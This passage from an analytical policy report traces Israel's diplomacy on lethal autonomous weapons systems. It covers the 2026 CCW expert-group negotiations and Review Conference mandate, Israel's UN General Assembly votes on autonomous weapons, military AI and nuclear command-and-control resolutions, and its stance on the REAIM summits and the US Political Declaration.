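The result suits Israel well, but Israel did not necessarily cause it. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The record connects Israel most directly to two of the losses. On 1 September, Israel asked to remove the passage on ethical considerations from the measure on command, and to replace the requirement that a human authorize changes to the mission. Its influence on even these two losses is uncertain. The chair's Thursday draft still had a provision on material modifications, and the group eventually dropped the authorization requirement without adopting Israel's alternative. Türkiye had also wanted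 to loosen that provision.

Israel's role in the deletion of the language on predictability is harder to establish. Its 2024 submission shows that it would have welcomed the deletion, but not that it asked for it. This language had also disappeared once before. Ahead of the March 2026 session, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted complaints that the draft lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability. According to Ireland, it was back by June, and Mexico welcomed it on 2 September in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). In den Bosch still defended the paragraph the next day, while acknowledging that some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed concepts of IHL.

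The deletion of reviews after modification is less consistent with Israel's position, since Israel conducts weapons reviews and recommends them to others. It could still object to being required to conduct them. Türkiye openly objected to such a requirement, arguing that the draft borrowed from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. Israel has not joined the Protocol either and may have shared the objection, but that is an inference.

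Delegations also negotiated between Thursday and Saturday without a public transcript, so it is unclear whether a given state demanded a deletion, traded it for something else, or only observed.

### Israel's reaction in September

Israel spoke at the preparatory meeting on 7 September and repeated its points almost word for word the next day. In the first statement, according to the United Nations transcript, it called the GGE's work "a significant milestone" and the latest proof that the CCW was the most appropriate forum. It added that the outcome "does not prejudge the nature of our agreed recommendations and possible elements" and that states should view it that way. It said it was ready to continue "the constructive discussion" under whatever mandate the parties chose in November.

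In the first statement, Israel also mentioned "rogue states" and their terrorist proxies, and complained that terrorist organizations abuse international law. Israel did not connect these concerns to LAWS, but it did raise in the CCW the kind of security concern that Antebi had emphasized.

Israel took a different tone from Russia, which told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussions. Israel had repeated a week earlier that existing IHL was sufficient, but it now left this out and set no such condition on the next mandate. It may have become more flexible, or it may have seen no need to object, since the report left the legal question open and the next decision would again require consensus. Israel's use of the word "discussion" slightly favours the second explanation, because most of the states around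 it were asking for negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the Review Conference endorse the set of elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The second recommendation left the parties with a wide choice. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had written a paper on the options.

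By September the main positions were clear. Austria, Ireland, Norway and Brazil wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, although Norway would also have accepted guidelines and other practical measures. France also preferred a negotiating mandate but was ready to look for something everyone could accept. The United States asked for several years, more meetings and expert subgroups, and wanted states to exchange information about how they apply the law. It spoke of developing "an instrument" but did not call for a binding one. Russia wanted more discussion. Panama doubted that more discussion was worth the money, and proposed cutting the group to five days of meetings if it was only going to repeat itself.

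Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for LAWS, so Peru had to find a compromise. It wanted a mandate bold enough to allow substantive progress but balanced enough to win broad support. The parties finished on 21 November, a day later than planned, with a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument. They again left the instrument's legal status open.

This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, because the group must now work on the instrument itself. Treaty supporters can try to make that instrument a protocol. Israel can take part without conceding that the outcome should be binding, and can still withhold its consent at the end.

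Reuters named Israel among the opponents of binding rules, which matches everything Israel has argued since 2024. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report under a headline that said Israel opposed the talks themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the procedure, under which a formal objection from Israel would have stopped the mandate, or with Israel's statements in September, when it twice said it was ready to continue.

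The headline may still be partly true. In September Israel had offered to continue a discussion, and in November the parties gave the group a more ambitious task. Israel may have argued against that task but chosen not to block it, to avoid being isolated or driving the subject out of the CCW. The adoption shows only that Israel was willing to accept talks whose legal result remained open.

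## How Israel votes at the General Assembly and which declarations it joins

Israel abstained on the General Assembly's first two resolutions on LAWS, in 2023 and 2024, and voted against the third in 2025. It can block a text in Geneva but not in New York, so its General Assembly vote records its position without deciding the outcome. The tallies below list votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

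| Resolution | What the Assembly asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly | Israel's vote in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| 79/62 (2024) | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and further exchanges among states | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against |

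*Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported that Israel had also abstained in the committee in 2023. In 2026, 163 states supported a fourth text in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Israel's vote cannot be inferred from that total, so its latest confirmed vote on LAWS was in December 2025.

### From abstaining to voting no

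The United Nations roll call shows that 15 states abstained in 2024. Of these, only Israel voted no in 2025. Six others, including China, Iran and Türkiye, abstained again, and India switched to yes. The other five no votes in 2025 came from Burundi and the United States, which had voted yes in 2024, and from Belarus, North Korea and Russia, which had also voted no in 2024. The 2025 names come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

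An index in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that Israel explained its vote in the committee. The drafts, vote tallies and other governments' statements make some motives more plausible than others, but only Israel's explanation could show what reason it gave.

One possible motive is that the text had become stronger. Its third operative paragraph called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements with a view to future negotiations. The GGE's mandate at the time did not mention negotiations and left the nature of any instrument open. The United States told the committee that this paragraph and one other did "not reflect what has been agreed to in the CCW", according to the United Nations transcript. Russia complained that the sponsors were trying to revise the GGE's mandate. Israel's emphasis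 in Geneva on not prejudging the outcome suggests it had a similar objection.

States voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 draft, and this one drew the most opposition, with five votes against in the committee and five in the full Assembly. The tallies do not show which states these were, but Israel was probably among them, since only six states opposed the whole resolution.

But the text was stronger only in some respects. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not provide for more consultations. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns but repeated that the CCW was the right forum.

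Other governments with reservations like Israel's did not vote no. The United Kingdom spoke for fifteen states, including Canada, Japan, Poland and Türkiye, which insisted that any negotiations take place in the CCW and not prejudge their outcome. Israel was not in the group. None of the fifteen opposed the resolution in the full Assembly, although Poland and Türkiye abstained. Iran also abstained, because it objected to widening the subject from lethal autonomous weapons to autonomous weapons in general and preferred the GGE as the forum. Israel might have given the same reasons. The wording gave Israel a reason to withhold support, but it does not explain why Israel moved from abstaining to voting no.

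### Was the objection to a second forum?

Israel abstained on resolution 79/62, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) described as creating "a new forum under UN auspices". A year later, it voted against a General Assembly resolution that only encouraged states to hold further exchanges and did not specify a venue or format. If Israel's main concern was still that work outside the CCW would fragment the discussion, it should have opposed the first resolution more strongly than the second.

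The informal consultations in New York in May 2025 may have hardened Israel's view. Stop Killer Robots says 96 states attended. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows that the programme covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, as well as regional conferences on LAWS. Much of this overlapped with the GGE's work, though states outside the CCW could take part on equal terms. Russia afterwards saw "no added value" in the consultations, and the United States called them "not helpful". It is unconfirmed whether Israel spoke there, and if it did, it could have been to argue that the subject belongs in another forum.

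The 2025 resolution also put LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. The United States objected that the GGE would still be at work then and the outcome of the Review Conference would not be known. Israel could reasonably have shared this concern, because a vote in New York just before the conference would put pressure on states that were resisting a treaty in Geneva. Four states voted against the agenda paragraph, but only one voted against the paragraph that mentioned the New York consultations, so most of the resolution's six opponents did not mind that reference enough to vote against it.

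### The change in the American vote

The timing fits the American explanation best. In 2023 the United States told the committee it was "pleased to support" the first draft, although it opposed a parallel process and thought the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). It hoped the Secretary-General's report would help the GGE. It voted yes again in 2024.

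Israel abstained both times, so it was not simply copying the American vote. But if it had voted no in 2024, it would have joined only Belarus, North Korea and Russia. By 2025 it could vote no alongside the United States, its closest ally. This is close to Antebi's advice that Israel work with like-minded states.

The two governments also voted together on other subjects that day, including casting the only votes against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 states supported. This makes it more plausible that they coordinated on LAWS, though two governments with similar objections could also have voted the same way without coordinating.

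Both the text and the American vote probably mattered. Israel already disliked efforts to steer the GGE towards a treaty, and the American switch made it easier to say so. Israel's statements in Geneva support the first point. The second is inferred from the timing, and a government would be unlikely to give that reason in public.

A year later in Geneva, Israel accepted a mandate to elaborate an instrument, which suggests that it was not refusing all further work. That mandate is at least as ambitious as completing a set of elements with a view to negotiations, although Israel keeps its veto in the CCW.

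### Parts of the LAWS resolution that Israel did not oppose

One paragraph of the 2025 text affirmed that international law applies to these weapons, and Russia complained that it included human rights law. No state voted against the paragraph. In the full Assembly, 147 states voted for it and nine abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will. Israel must therefore have supported it, abstained or not voted, although it has elsewhere objected to mixing human rights law with the law of armed conflict.

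Russia criticised three paragraphs for reducing the consequences of LAWS to risks and threats. Israel could have made the same complaint, since it argues that these weapons may have humanitarian benefits, but it did not vote against any of the three.

### Artificial intelligence in the military domain

The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored a separate series of resolutions on military artificial intelligence. The subject is wider than LAWS, since armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan logistics and advise commanders. The first resolution, 79/239, dates from 2024. The second passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel voted against it, along with Burundi, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

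This vote is harder to explain than the one on LAWS because the text was mild. Its main new element was a plan for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors wanted to go step by step and "do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). By then 63 states had joined as co-sponsors.

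Israel was among the four governments that requested votes on the draft or its paragraphs, but Reaching Critical Will lists no Israeli explanation of vote. Israel did explain its vote on the LAWS resolution, but it was not among the governments that requested a vote on it.

Israel sometimes separates its objection to a paragraph from its view of the whole text. At the same committee meeting, it requested a vote on one paragraph of a resolution about disarmament and development. The paragraph referred favourably to the final document of a Non-Aligned Movement summit. Israel said it had not taken part in drafting that document and disagreed with its content, but had joined the consensus on the whole resolution in the past. It opposed the whole text on military AI, which suggests either that its objection was broader or that it was less interested in keeping the rest of the text.

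The other opponents' reasons are hard to reconcile, so they do little to explain Israel's vote. Russia accused the sponsors of promoting "an exclusively Western approach" based on the concept of responsible use. The United States had launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, so it can hardly have voted no for that reason. Israel probably did not either. Russia said the concept appeared in two preambular paragraphs, and only two states voted against each of them in the committee. Russia and Iran had both announced that they would vote against such language, and if they did, they cast all the negative votes.

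Opposition was somewhat greater in the operative part. Three states voted against the paragraph on the Geneva exchanges and four against the next. Israel may have been among them, and an objection to another UN discussion would fit its general preference for the CCW. But the argument against duplication is weaker here, because the CCW deals with weapons and the GGE's mandate covers only LAWS, which leaves out much of military AI, such as logistics software.

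It is also unclear whether Israel's 2025 vote was a reversal like the one on LAWS, because its vote on the 2024 resolution is unconfirmed.

### A vote on human control of nuclear weapons

The Assembly adopted a third text on AI that day, about the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. It demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over those systems until they have eliminated the weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Israel voted against the text, as did France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

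This vote is poor evidence of what Israel thinks about human control of conventional weapons, on which it has set out a legal argument. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also opposed the resolution, although they had stated in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they evidently had reasons other than opposition to human control. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and a public commitment about how it would control them might seem to confirm that it has them. This may be why it opposed the resolution, but Israel has not said so.

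### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The summits issue non-binding texts that states may endorse. Israel took part in the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but did not sign its call to action, Reuters reported. The call was modest, inviting states to develop national strategies and keep talking. More than 60 states signed it, including China and the United States.

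Reuters did not report why Israel was absent from the list. The text created no legal duty, so fear of one cannot be the reason. Israel may have disliked some of the wording, seen the summits as one more forum outside the CCW, or wanted to see the American declaration first.

About 60 states endorsed the second text, the "Blueprint for Action" agreed in Seoul in September 2024. It was more specific than the first and included a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed, and China and the United States were among those that declined, according to Reuters. Israel's position on the Seoul and A Coruña texts is unconfirmed. If Israel did not sign in 2026, it was in the majority, and that would be much weaker evidence of its views than its decision in The Hague.

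Israel's votes at the General Assembly are weak evidence that it does not object strongly to the REAIM summits. Russia complained that two paragraphs of the 2025 resolution on military AI promoted REAIM, which it called non-inclusive, but no state voted against either paragraph in the committee or the full Assembly. Israel was willing to challenge such references, as it had just objected to a favourable mention of another document that it had not helped to draft.

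### The American declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI at the Hague summit, and published a revised version in November 2023. Governments that endorse it undertake, among other things, to:

- conduct legal reviews of military AI where appropriate;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses;
- train personnel to understand what the systems can and cannot do;
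- test systems rigorously for their intended uses;
- keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

None of these non-binding commitments requires a person to approve each strike. The declaration places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", which lets commanders exercise their judgment beforehand.

Nearly all of the declaration is compatible with Israel's position. Israel already reviews new weapons, and in the GGE it supported the language on a responsible chain of command. The first version of the declaration also contained a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, which might have been difficult for Israel. The United States dropped it from the revised version, though there is no evidence that it did so for Israel's benefit.

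It is unconfirmed whether Israel has endorsed the declaration, or what standing the declaration has under the present American administration. An endorsement would show that Israel accepts common standards if they are voluntary and written by an ally. A refusal would be more surprising, because the declaration is not legally binding and does not demand human control. It might mean that Israel prefers to make its own rules and stay free to change them, as Antebi advised.
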